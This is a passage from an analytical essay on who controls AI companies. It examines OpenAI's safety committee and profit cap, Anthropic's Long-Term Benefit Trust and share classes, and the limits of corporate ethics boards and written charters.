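The appointment gives the committee the technical expertise that Weiss fears mission guardians will lack, and makes the committee less likely to assume that all is well. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, wrote that there was a meaningful risk of catastrophic loss of control over AI "in the very near term" and that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticizing OpenAI's practices.

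Even an expert committee depends on employees to tell it what is going wrong. In early October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni told the committee and two other bodies that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up. OpenAI cited a "significant breach of trust" and denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Outsiders cannot easily judge who is right, but if other employees believe the researchers, they will tell the committee less.

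### Is the control illusory?

Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, called the new arrangement "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". That claim is defensible on paper, because the Foundation appoints every director of the company, and a committee on which investors have no vote can legally stop a product for reasons unrelated to profit.

Robert Weissman, co-president of the consumer group Public Citizen, disagreed on the day the restructuring closed. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that he called the Foundation's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that the charity had ever imposed its values on the company. He expected the Foundation to serve the company's interests, as an ordinary corporate foundation does. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* raised a similar doubt because the boards of the Foundation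 and the company were nearly identical and their members largely deferred to Altman.

Taken literally, Weissman's claim was too strong. The charity's board tried and failed to impose its judgment in November 2023, and Kolter has since testified to two formal requests for delay. But two delays of unknown length, described by the committee's own chair, do not show that the Foundation would block something the company badly wanted. The shared boards make this difficult to test, because the public cannot tell whether a director talked the company out of a bad idea early or never raised the subject.

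If most Foundation directors were loyal mainly to the company, their power over appointments would protect them and the managers they support from Microsoft and other large shareholders, rather than serve the public. Not For Private Gain cites a February 2025 report in the *Financial Times* that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the charity, possibly to fend off a takeover by Musk. Such rights can both serve the public and protect insiders, and only the directors' behavior would show which purpose matters more. Christiano sensibly proposed in his statement that the world should judge AI developers by behavior and results that outsiders can verify. For the committee, that would mean publishing its decisions, including those in which it approved a model.

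### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, according to ABC News' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). It then delayed its plans, and in November its president, Greg Brockman, said he thought the company would be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). As of September, Not For Private Gain knew of no amendment to the company's charter and no action that would have required notice to the attorneys general.

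The memorandum does not end the Foundation's powers when the company lists. Cutting the Class N rights as part of a listing would require the Foundation's consent and 21 days' notice to California. The committee's approval right is harder to assess because it depends on the unpublished contract, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the right would survive a listing. A listing would also make it easier for Microsoft to sell its shares. If it did, the buyers would gain the power to decide whether a two-thirds vote against a director can succeed.

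## Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, listing on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026. LaCroix's *Thinking About Anthropic’s Governance Structure* calls it the largest initial public offering of all time. Public shareholders own part of Anthropic but have almost no say in its decisions. Seven founders control just over half of the votes on most questions, and a trust with no financial stake in the company chooses four of the seven directors.

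### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic was already a public benefit corporation (PBC) when it set up the trust in 2023. Anthropic explained that this status does not make directors accountable to the public or give them an incentive to serve it. The trust was meant to provide that accountability and incentive, at least for the few decisions with consequences far beyond the company.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a purpose trust with the same aim as Anthropic, which is to combine profit with the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The trustees therefore have to care about profit too. According to Morley and colleagues, the lawyers who designed the trust, the company's founders thought it could lead on safety only if it also led in technology and sales.

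The trust has five seats for trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. It holds a special share, called Class T, that lets it elect and remove some of Anthropic's directors. At first it could elect one of five directors, and it was to gain a second and then a third as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. An earlier version of the company's charter, quoted in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, gave the trust the right to elect the third on May 24, 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. Anthropic had raised more than twice that amount by November 2024, so the trust could probably have chosen a majority of the board during 2025.

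Directors chosen by the trust did not form a majority of Anthropic's board until April 14, 2026, when the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to one of its seven seats. Anthropic announced the new majority, but the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston points out that it did not last long. Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, stepped down on May 22, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three by the shareholders. The trust had not filled his seat by early October.

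The trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and it has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. It does not run the company from day to day or set its strategy, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, an account of the final prospectus. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule about who makes the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. To stop a release, Anthropic's trustees have to find directors who will order a halt, whereas OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can order one itself.

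### Five classes of shares

The trust was originally going to be the only body with special powers in the listed company. Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) compares the seven drafts of Anthropic's prospectus and finds no founders' share in the first. Anthropic added one while regulators were reviewing its drafts, and ended up with five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
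|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders, among others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |
| N | Mostly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |
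| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on a few special matters | No |

Anthropic's Class N shares give the large cloud companies a share of the profits but no shareholder vote. If they sell to an unaffiliated buyer, the shares turn into Class A and regain their votes. Anthropic's own Public Benefit Fund cannot vote either. It holds almost 847 million Class N shares, roughly a twentieth of the company, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. OpenAI also has a Class N stock, but it is unrelated to Anthropic's and is a powerful class.

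The Class F share's votes are proportional to the number of Class A votes, so new investors cannot dilute it. If there are 10 billion Class A votes, the Class F share counts for about 10.04 billion. The share belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei (the chief executive), Daniela Amodei (the president), Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, so any four can direct it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes, although some decisions need more than four. If the founders cannot form a majority, the share's votes are generally split in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

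The founders also own ordinary shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings for September 30, 2026 that add up to about 1.7 billion shares, including some stock options. That is roughly a tenth of the company, judging by the size of the Public Benefit Fund's stake. If all seven founders vote the same way, they have at least 55% of the general vote.

Anthropic justified this arrangement in its prospectus by saying that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission" and that their control would put that mission ahead of market forces, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The argument has some merit. The seven left OpenAI together and have stayed together for more than five years, and sharing control among seven people is safer than giving it to one, as SpaceX did with Musk. But founder control is hard to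 reconcile with Anthropic's reasons for creating the trust. In 2023 Anthropic wanted somebody without a financial stake to hold the company to its purpose. The founders' ordinary shares were worth about $150 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation expected before the listing, although they have pledged to give most of their equity away.

Founder control is also quite normal. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. The trust is the unusual part of Anthropic's structure. It evidently did not deter buyers, but that is not evidence about Weiss's typical startup.

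Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company" from some rules, including the requirement that an independent committee nominate directors. Anthropic qualifies because its independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*. This made the committee less independent, but it probably has little effect on the trust's four seats, which the trustees fill themselves.

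### Replacing the chief executive

If the trustees decided that Dario Amodei should no longer run Anthropic, they would have to persuade the four directors they appoint, because the decision belongs to the board. Those four could then outvote the other three. If any of the four refused, the trustees could replace them. The founders could not stop this in an ordinary shareholder vote, because their 50.1% lets them elect only the other three directors.

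The trust lost its majority on the most important questions by leaving a seat empty for months. With three directors on each side, a motion to dismiss Amodei would tie. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by a LessWrong writer using the name loops (2026), the charter in force shortly before the listing let the chief executive break ties unless he had a conflict of interest. Amodei would presumably have one in a vote on his own job, but a tied motion fails anyway. On other subjects, such as whether to delay a model, he could have broken the tie himself.

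It is also hard to tell who the trust's directors are. When Anthropic announced in February 2026 that Chris Liddell, a former White House official, was joining the board, it did not mention the trust, and loops inferred by elimination that the trust had chosen him. Kingston at first read the April announcement in the same way but later thought it more likely that Anthropic was counting Daniela Amodei as one of the trust's directors. If Kingston is right, the majority announced in April included a founder who is the chief executive's sister. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, the rules for one of the trust's four seats are also more complicated than those for the other three. The trust's majority may therefore be less secure than the count of four out of seven suggests.

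Even with four loyal directors, the trustees would have to withstand opposition in the week after the dismissal. OpenAI's directors voted to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but pressure from staff, Microsoft and other investors led to his reinstatement. Anthropic's trustees would have less to fear from investors, because the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026. Nobody could threaten to cut off its funding, as the investor does in Weiss's model.

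Suppliers are a bigger problem. Anthropic has agreed to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, and it owes the money whether or not it uses the computers. A new chief executive who wanted to slow down would still have to pay. The seven founders could also leave together and take many of the roughly 5,300 employees with them. Nothing in the share structure prevents that, and the employees have far more reason to trust the founders than trustees most of them have probably never met.

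The founders could not easily replace Amodei on their own, either. Four of them could outvote him inside Founder LLC and use the Class F share to replace three directors, but they would still need a vote from at least one of the trust's directors.

### Selling the company

A merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders. At Anthropic, the trust's directors can block a merger on the board, and the founders can block it in the shareholder vote. The founders could defeat a bid at 30% above the market price even if every other shareholder supported it. If the founders and the trust's directors both wanted a sale, the public shareholders could not stop it. Anthropic told investors that they generally won't be able to change the outcome of a vote "regardless of how they vote".

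The bidder could instead bypass the board by buying shares directly from investors. Even if it bought every Class A share on the market, it would have less than half of the general vote and no say over the trust's four seats. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights through Founder LLC* reports that Anthropic acknowledged its structure could make an unwanted merger or takeover offer more difficult.

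The trust also has a right to early warning. According to loops, the charter required Anthropic to notify the trust before a majority of its shares changed hands and before it transferred a sufficiently capable model. The rule about models is important because a company could hand over its technology without its shares changing hands. Notice gives the trustees time to speak to their directors or replace them, but it does not give them a veto.

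Anthropic has thoroughly blocked the kind of hostile bid that causes amoral drift in Hart and Zingales's theory. Its directors can also turn down the highest price, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation (PBC). Neither protection helps if the founders themselves drift towards profit, because they would be the ones accepting the offer in a sale.

### Abolishing the trust

Anthropic provided for major changes to the trust from the start, and Morley and colleagues describe three ways to make them. The trustees and shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also do so, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board. A large majority of the shareholders can also make changes without the trustees' consent.

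Fried and Reiter call this supermajority removal clause a kill switch, while Anthropic calls it a "failsafe". Anthropic included it because the trust was new and untested, and it thought shareholders needed protection in case the trustees behaved badly. The required majority rises over time because Anthropic expected to learn from experience and thought a firmer commitment would be necessary as its technology became more powerful.

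In 2024 critics argued that the clause might leave the trust powerless. Anthropic had not published the thresholds, and a few investors, perhaps only Amazon and Google, might own enough shares to meet them. Even if investors never used the clause, trustees who knew they could lose their powers would avoid any decision that might lead investors to use it.

Fried and Reiter agree that the clause makes the trustees more likely to do too little, but they are less troubled by it because it also limits the harm trustees could do to investors. They think few companies will ever again choose guardians whom investors cannot remove. If they are right, a public that rejects the clause will usually get a company with no trust, and Anthropic's compromise looks better compared with that than with an ideal trust.

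The listing changed who could use the clause. Amazon and Google hold non-voting shares, so they could no longer bring down the trust as the critics had feared, unless some law gave them a vote. The founders gained new power over the clause. Before the listing, a press report put the threshold for using it at 85% of the voting power. If that figure still applies and the Class F share counts towards it, whether the clause can be used depends on how the founders vote.

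| Founders' decision | Share of Class A votes needed to abolish the trust |
|---|---|
| A majority in favor | About 70% |
| No majority, so the Class F share follows the Class A vote | 85% |
| A majority against | Impossible, since all Class A votes together make up only 49.9% |

Other shareholders could therefore abolish the trust against the wishes of some founders, but not against those of a majority of them. This would be true at any threshold above one half. If the Class F share did not count, the founders could still vote their ordinary shares, and at an 85% threshold, abolishing the trust over their opposition would require about 95% of all other Class A votes. That is unachievable in practice because many small shareholders never vote.

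According to thezvi's account, the founders can overrule the trust together with the employees. If this simply takes 85% of the votes, founders and employees would have to hold about 70% of the Class A votes between them, which seems like a lot. More likely, the employees' Class E shares count significantly towards this decision, or the threshold has changed. Under the plan as first leaked in September, the employee shares would break ties on some corporate issues, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026).

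Under the charter that loops examined in October, converting the trust's share into ordinary stock required the trust's consent as well as large majorities of several classes. The power to remove the trust without its consent therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. Libnanews reports that the Class T share still has its own conditions for amendment after the listing.

The prospectus shows that investors, the critics' concern in 2024, are no longer the main threat to the trust. A disagreement between the trustees and the founders would now weaken the trust's otherwise strong position. If the trustees dismissed Dario Amodei, they would be opposing the founders and employees, the same sort of coalition that defeated OpenAI's board. This time, if thezvi is right, the coalition would have the votes to legally abolish the trust.

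The founders have some reasons to hesitate to abolish the trust. They created it, and a listed company would have to abolish it publicly and explain why. The vote would take time, and the trustees could change directors in the meantime. Employees might not support the move either. Their Class E votes are almost entirely proportional to the shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's employees had a financial reason to back Altman, whereas Anthropic gives these votes to people who have already agreed to give up some of their financial interest.

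### How independent are the trustees?

Anthropic chose the first trustees because it wanted them to be independent but also to work closely with the company. For the same reason, current trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive before they appoint anyone, although they don't have to follow the advice. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help to preserve the mission but also raises questions about the trustees' independence. Frazier also called relying on five individuals "a gamble of sorts".

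This objection gets weaker as the trust's membership changes. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in June 2026, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October. They serve with the trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. All four have reputations of their own and no obvious need for Anthropic's approval. However, nobody outside the trust can check how much the company influenced their selection.

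Trustee turnover is another problem. Anthropic (2026) announced in January that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, had joined the trust, but he was not among the trustees that fall. At one point mid-year, only three of the five seats were filled, and one was still empty when Anthropic published its prospectus in October. One-year terms are meant to make trustees assess one another regularly, but they also mean that trustees may leave just as they are beginning to understand the company.

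Few of the trustees have worked on making AI systems safe. Kingston thought that they covered foreign policy and economic disruption well but not the risk of losing control of AI, although Bernanke had endorsed a book warning of human extinction from superhuman AI. To thezvi, the trust looks like a body for good governance, not for AI safety. Stubbs adds scientific expertise and has advised the government on national security. But Anthropic's trust has nobody comparable to Christiano, an alignment researcher who is now on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Weiss's concern about guardians who know less than the founders applies strongly here, since several of Anthropic's founders are among the best-known researchers in the field.

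Information is especially important to the trustees, who may ask Anthropic for any information or resources reasonably suited to the trust's purpose. Anthropic can refuse only on fairly narrow grounds, such as protecting customers' confidential information or avoiding costs that clearly exceed the benefit. The greater difficulty is that the trustees have to know what to ask for, and the people who can tell them work for the company. OpenAI's old board had the same problem, despite its full legal authority.

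Someone also needs the power to act if the trustees neglect their purpose. Under the trust agreement, Anthropic itself can take them to court, and so can groups of shareholders who have owned a large enough stake for long enough. The waiting period would keep out an activist who bought shares, forced a change and sold at a profit. But the company and its large shareholders are the most likely to think the trustees too cautious, so trustees who never did anything would have little reason to fear a lawsuit from them. OpenAI's structure is better in this respect, because two attorneys general can take its charity to court on the public's behalf.

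Unpublished documents make all of this harder to judge. In October, loops called on Anthropic to release both the trust agreement and a separate voting agreement that the trust appears to have joined. The voting agreement might require the trust to appoint directors in a particular way, which would matter more than the trustees' backgrounds. Anthropic had three years to publish these terms before it sold shares to the public. It reasonably describes the trust as an experiment, but outsiders can't easily learn from it without seeing the terms.

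### After the founders

Founder control has no expiry date. It starts to end only if fewer than three of the seven founders remain eligible members of Founder LLC for 90 days in a row. After a further 450-day transition, Anthropic takes back the Class F and Class E shares without payment, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. If five founders left on the same day, the remaining two would still control the share for most of the roughly year and a half this process takes, unless Founder LLC dissolved or something else ended the arrangement early.

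The trust would keep its four seats, and the Class A shareholders would elect the other three directors. The board would also become staggered, with directors serving three-year terms and only about a third of them up for election each year. Many companies once used staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but most large American ones have dropped them because they make directors less responsive to shareholders. The Standard connects the staggered board to Anthropic's long-standing worry about AI falling into the wrong hands.

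While the trust exists, staggered board elections add little protection, since a hostile investor could never win more than three of the seven seats. They would matter much more without the trust. With directors elected in groups of two, two and three, a new owner could replace at most three in one year and would need a second election to gain a majority. The directors would have at least a year to find another buyer or persuade shareholders to change their minds.

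The trustees would have more influence over a chief executive who was not a founder and had no block of votes behind them. But they would also lose the founders' protection from investors. An 85% removal threshold would then depend on Class A votes alone, and Amazon and Google could add to those votes by selling their shares to unaffiliated buyers. Anthropic says it also planned for the end of the trust, to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Without the trust, Anthropic's directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, but there would be no trustees to replace them if they did not.

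## What can ethics boards and written charters prevent?

Anthropic's trustees can replace directors who ignore the company's purpose, but most other bodies that AI companies have created to restrain themselves have no such power. An ethics board is a group that a company asks to review its conduct. Some companies also publish a charter of principles, which is different from the legal charter that sets out shareholders' rights. A company can adopt an ethics board or a charter of principles without changing its shares or voting rights, and can usually drop either just as easily.

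### From advice to a veto

Suppose a company called Tern sets up an ethics board, and the board wants six months of tests before a new model is released. If the board can only advise, Tern may release the model anyway. Releasing early is worth $35 million to the shareholders, so the advice matters only if ignoring it would cost them more than that. If the members would resign in public and drive away $50 million of sales, their advice would work as well as a veto, but a threat to drive away $10 million would not stop the release.

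Tern could also sign a contract promising to obey the board. But courts usually make a company that breaks a contract pay compensation rather than do what it promised, and an ethics board that Tern ignored would have no financial loss to be compensated for. Rights from a special class of shares, or from the company's legal charter, are generally easier to enforce. Anthropic's trust has such rights, while OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee depends partly on an unpublished contract. Few companies give a board more than an advisory role, because a binding board limits what they can do.

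### Duties, members and votes

The board's duties set the limit on what it can stop.

| Duty | What the board can stop |
|---|---|
| Advise directors and managers | Nothing, unless they listen or fear the publicity |
| Interpret the company's principles | A project that clearly breaks them, if managers accept the ruling |
| Review models and research before release | A release, if it needs the board's approval |
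| Guard against extreme risks | The most dangerous projects, if the board hears about them in time |
| Choose company directors | Almost anything, but slowly and indirectly |

A board's legal form affects how long it survives a disagreement. Employees on an internal board know the company and can learn things informally, but managers can dismiss them or close the board. In 2022 Twitter fired several members of its Ethical AI team, which in effect closed it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the year after the restructuring, lists four safety teams that OpenAI dissolved in roughly two years, including the Preparedness team, which it dissolved shortly before the Hugging Face incident. These were working teams, not ethics boards, but an internal board is just as easy to close. An external board is harder to intimidate, but it sees mostly what the company chooses to show it.

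The choice of members matters most at the start, because a bad first selection can end a board before it does any work. Directors listen to well-known members, but those members rarely have much time. Axon, which makes Tasers, paid members of its policing ethics board $5,000 a year plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended, and held two official meetings a year. A board that meets twice a year cannot review a model due for release next month unless it can also call emergency meetings.

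Voting rules can matter as much as members' opinions. Suppose Tern's board has nine members and acts by a two-thirds majority, or six votes. If the board must vote to halt a release, four members who trust Tern can keep the release on schedule. If the board must vote to approve a release, four members who distrust Tern can stop it. Absences make the difference larger. With three members away, a halt needs every remaining vote under the first rule, while one doubter can block a release under the second.

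Even a board with a veto can't stop a danger it doesn't know about. A company can withhold test results, deliver them late or hide them in a very long document. Managers' reports tend to be too optimistic and whistleblowers' reports may be too pessimistic, so a board needs several sources, preferably including the company's internal auditors and outside experts it can hire itself. Using these sources takes money, and a company that pays its board year by year can threaten to stop paying. Paying several years in advance, through a separate trust, mostly removes that threat.

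### Google's council and Axon's board

In 2019 Google announced an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and closed it about a week later, before it had reviewed anything. Its members included Kay Coles James, the president of a right-wing think tank, and Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company. Google employees petitioned against the appointments, and another member, Alessandro Acquisti, resigned publicly. Google had chosen the members badly, but it could also close the council without a vote or any legal step.

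Axon's ethics board lasted three years. In June 2022, Axon announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine of its 11 members resigned. Axon paused the project, so the members probably had some influence. But they could resign in protest only once, and their resignations effectively ended the board.

### DeepMind's attempt to become independent

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, tried to get much stronger safeguards. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in *The Economist*'s magazine *1843*, describes an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement that the two companies signed in the year before the sale. The agreement stopped Google from taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property on its own and gave an ethics board sole control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created".

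Few ethics boards have had as much power on paper as DeepMind's, but it could not use that power until somebody agreed that AGI existed. In the meantime, Google supplied the money and the computers. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more independence. They suggested, among other things, a legal structure like a nonprofit's, because they thought that no single company should control such powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021, saying that more independence made no sense after all the money it had put into DeepMind. The founders probably had the most bargaining power before they sold the company.

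DeepMind has relied on internal councils since then. Under the 2025 version of its safety plan, quoted in *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" would review and approve the response when a model reached an alert threshold. The plan listed three of Google's own councils, joined by "and/or", so Google could choose which to ask. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that Google was moving a responsibility team of about 90 people out of DeepMind and into its lobbying and public policy organization. Some staff worried that the team would become less independent and less able to spot risks in new models.

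*Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, by thezvi, says Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for essentially whatever the government wants, including autonomous weapons. It calls the deal a cautionary tale because Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, had sold the company to Google on condition that nothing like this would happen.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta's Oversight Board has binding powers and secure funding. Meta pays several years' funding at a time into a purpose trust, which funds a separate company that hires the board's members. They work part-time, reportedly for six-figure salaries, and serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Meta chose the first trustees, but anyone can suggest new board members. Under its contract with the board, Meta must follow the board's rulings on whether particular posts stay on Facebook and Instagram.

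However, the board cannot set Meta's general rules, and it has no say over whether Meta releases an AI model. When Meta loosened its rules on speech in January 2025, the board could only complain afterwards that the company had acted hastily. Critics also accuse the board of avoiding controversial decisions and measuring its success badly. The board shows that a company can give an outside body money and authority that it can't easily take back. But the authority Meta gave up was over decisions about single posts, which rarely did its business much harm.

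### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI made an ambitious promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. It would settle the details case by case, but said a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

The promise addresses the race between developers, which Tern cannot slow by testing its own model. If Tern joined a careful competitor, one fewer company would be racing, and the leader would have more time for tests.

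The charter names nobody to judge whether its conditions have been met, so OpenAI's own leaders would decide. They would have to conclude that a competitor was both trustworthy and ahead, either of which they could dispute, and then give up most of their business.

The promise's timing condition is now the easiest to satisfy. Not For Private Gain cites an interview in which Altman said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that other OpenAI leaders and the head of the chipmaker Nvidia were also talking openly about AGI's arrival. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on September 3, Brockman welcomed reporters to the "AGI era" and said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." If he is right, the promise may no longer apply, because no competitor can now reach AGI before OpenAI.

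But that was a personal opinion, and the charter defines AGI by economically valuable work. TechTrenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* points out that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of tasks from 44 occupations, although even a high score there would not prove that a model could do whole jobs. The expert panel that was to verify any declaration of AGI has apparently been dropped too, since OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their deal in April 2026 so that OpenAI's payments no longer depend on technical progress. Brockman said there was "no contractual AGI triggering anymore".

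It is harder to say which competitor would qualify. Anthropic is the obvious candidate, and skandium argues in *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors* that OpenAI should give way to it. OpenAI could object by citing Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Axios quotes him as saying that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. That objection sets the bar too high. The charter asks for a safety-conscious project, and no project would ever qualify if it had to have solved alignment already.

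### Could anyone enforce it?

Neither Anthropic nor a member of the public could sue to make OpenAI help a competitor. The attorneys general have a slightly better chance, because their agreements with OpenAI cover the charter. Not For Private Gain quotes a lawyer in the Delaware office who called the charter "one of the key concessions that we got". But the promise has little legal force outside the certificate of incorporation, and a state would have to prove that a particular competitor was careful, close to building AGI and ahead of OpenAI, using a clause that describes only what a typical trigger "might be". An agreement between two leading companies to stop competing could also get them into trouble with antitrust regulators.

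OpenAI has not invoked the promise, and its recent statements suggest that it would not. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further. That could mean a joint pause, but it doesn't commit OpenAI to helping a competitor finish first. Euronews' *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman also promised to be open about when and why the company's principles change, yet the old charter was still on its website in September. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to say in its first annual report whether the promise stands and how it would carry it out.

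There is a respectable argument for dropping the 2018 promise. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Altman and Brockman wrote that competition gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. They proposed shared limits on how capable AI may become, whereas the promise would gather talent and computing power in one project. Someone who fears a monopoly over AGI more than a race could reasonably prefer the new position. In that case, OpenAI would do better to withdraw the promise openly than to leave it on the website.

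Other texts have changed with little notice. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* describes how OpenAI removed the word from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The change matters less than it sounds, because the charity's legal purpose stayed the same, but it shows how easily a company can edit a sentence that outsiders rely on.

### Reputation without constraint

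Ethics boards and charters can still be useful without legal force. Outside board members may notice a danger that everyone in the company has got used to. If a board publishes its advice, managers have to give reasons for rejecting it, and employees can appeal to a principle that is written down. Employees who are hard to replace have informal power, as OpenAI's staff showed in November 2023, and a shared charter may help them use that power together.

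Google's written AI principles did not help Turner, a researcher whose *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes trying to stop the Pentagon deal from inside. He lobbied Jeff Dean, one of Google's most senior scientists, and proposed a framework that nobody evaluated. Senior managers insisted that Google would not cave. After it signed, Hassabis said that the principles "haven't changed". Google had written them and also decided what they meant, so Turner had nobody to appeal to. He was also only one researcher, whereas OpenAI's staff had many people on their side and an employer ready to hire them.

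The law professor Lévesque (2026) argues more broadly, in *Public Good or Private Gain?*, that the leading AI companies all accept that AI is too important to leave to corporate incentives, then settle every conflict in favor of financial interest. "Every" is too strong, since Axon did pause its drones, but the incentive is real. Suppose an ethics board's reputation brings Tern $5 million of extra sales in a quiet year, and its public objection would cost $10 million. Tern profits from the board while they agree, but when they disagree, it releases the model anyway and still comes out $25 million ahead of waiting.

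Tern could make the board more useful without giving it a veto. It could let the board publish its advice, promise to answer that advice publicly before any release, fund the board several years ahead and give up the right to dismiss members for their opinions. These terms would constrain Tern very little in a year with few disputes, so a company that refuses them probably expects to ignore its board when they disagree.

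## Can a company bind itself in advance to share extreme profits?

A company can usually drop an ethics board once following its advice becomes expensive. It may likewise abandon a promise to share extreme profits, which costs almost nothing to make but could later cost trillions of dollars. OpenAI made such a promise in 2019, when it capped what investors could earn and pledged the rest to its charity, but withdrew it in 2025. Researchers have proposed a "windfall clause" that any AI company could sign, committing it to give away a rising share of its profits once they reached a noticeable fraction of the world's output.

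### How the cap worked and how it changed

Someone who put $10 million into OpenAI's first round in 2019 could receive at most $1 billion, and the charity owned everything above that. OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. Greg Brockman wrote that if OpenAI succeeded, it would create far more value than any existing company, with "all but a fraction" returned to the world, according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's newsletter, Obsolete.

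OpenAI published only the first-round cap. Press reports and court papers suggest that later caps were much lower. Weiss mentions a rumor that Microsoft's 2019 investment of $1 billion was capped at 20 times that amount. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* quotes Altman as saying in 2021 that the multiple was in "single digits now". Fortune (2023) reported that Microsoft, which invested another $10 billion in January 2023, would receive nearly half of OpenAI's financial returns until it reached a set cap.

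A firmer number comes from a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board, which emerged in the Musk trial. The memo projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion, about seven times the investment, according to the technology news site GeekWire. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target. The figure was probably also the cap, because a footnote said it would grow by 20% a year from 2025, and two press reports in 2023 had described the same annual rise in OpenAI's caps.

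That rise could eventually have wiped out the charity's claim, because a cap that rises this fast limits how quickly investors can profit but not their total profit. In *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, thezvi uses an estimate by the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine that all the investors' capped claims came to about $272 billion. If the company were worth $1 trillion, the charity's claim would be worth the remaining $728 billion. But if every cap rose by 20% a year, the company grew by 10% a year and nobody took any money out, the investors' claims would equal the value of the whole company after about 15 years, and the charity would get nothing.

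### The cap compared with the 26% stake

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the charity's claim with a fixed 26% stake. Let C be the total of the investors' capped claims and V the value of the company. Under the cap, the charity gets V − C, or nothing if V is smaller than C. Under the stake, it gets 0.26V. The charity therefore gets more under the cap once V exceeds C/0.74. If C is $1 trillion, that threshold is about $1.35 trillion. Using Levine's estimate of C, it is about $368 billion.

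| Value of the company | Charity's claim, if C is $1 trillion | Charity's claim, if C is $272 billion | 26% stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | $0 | $228 billion | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $0 | $728 billion | $260 billion |
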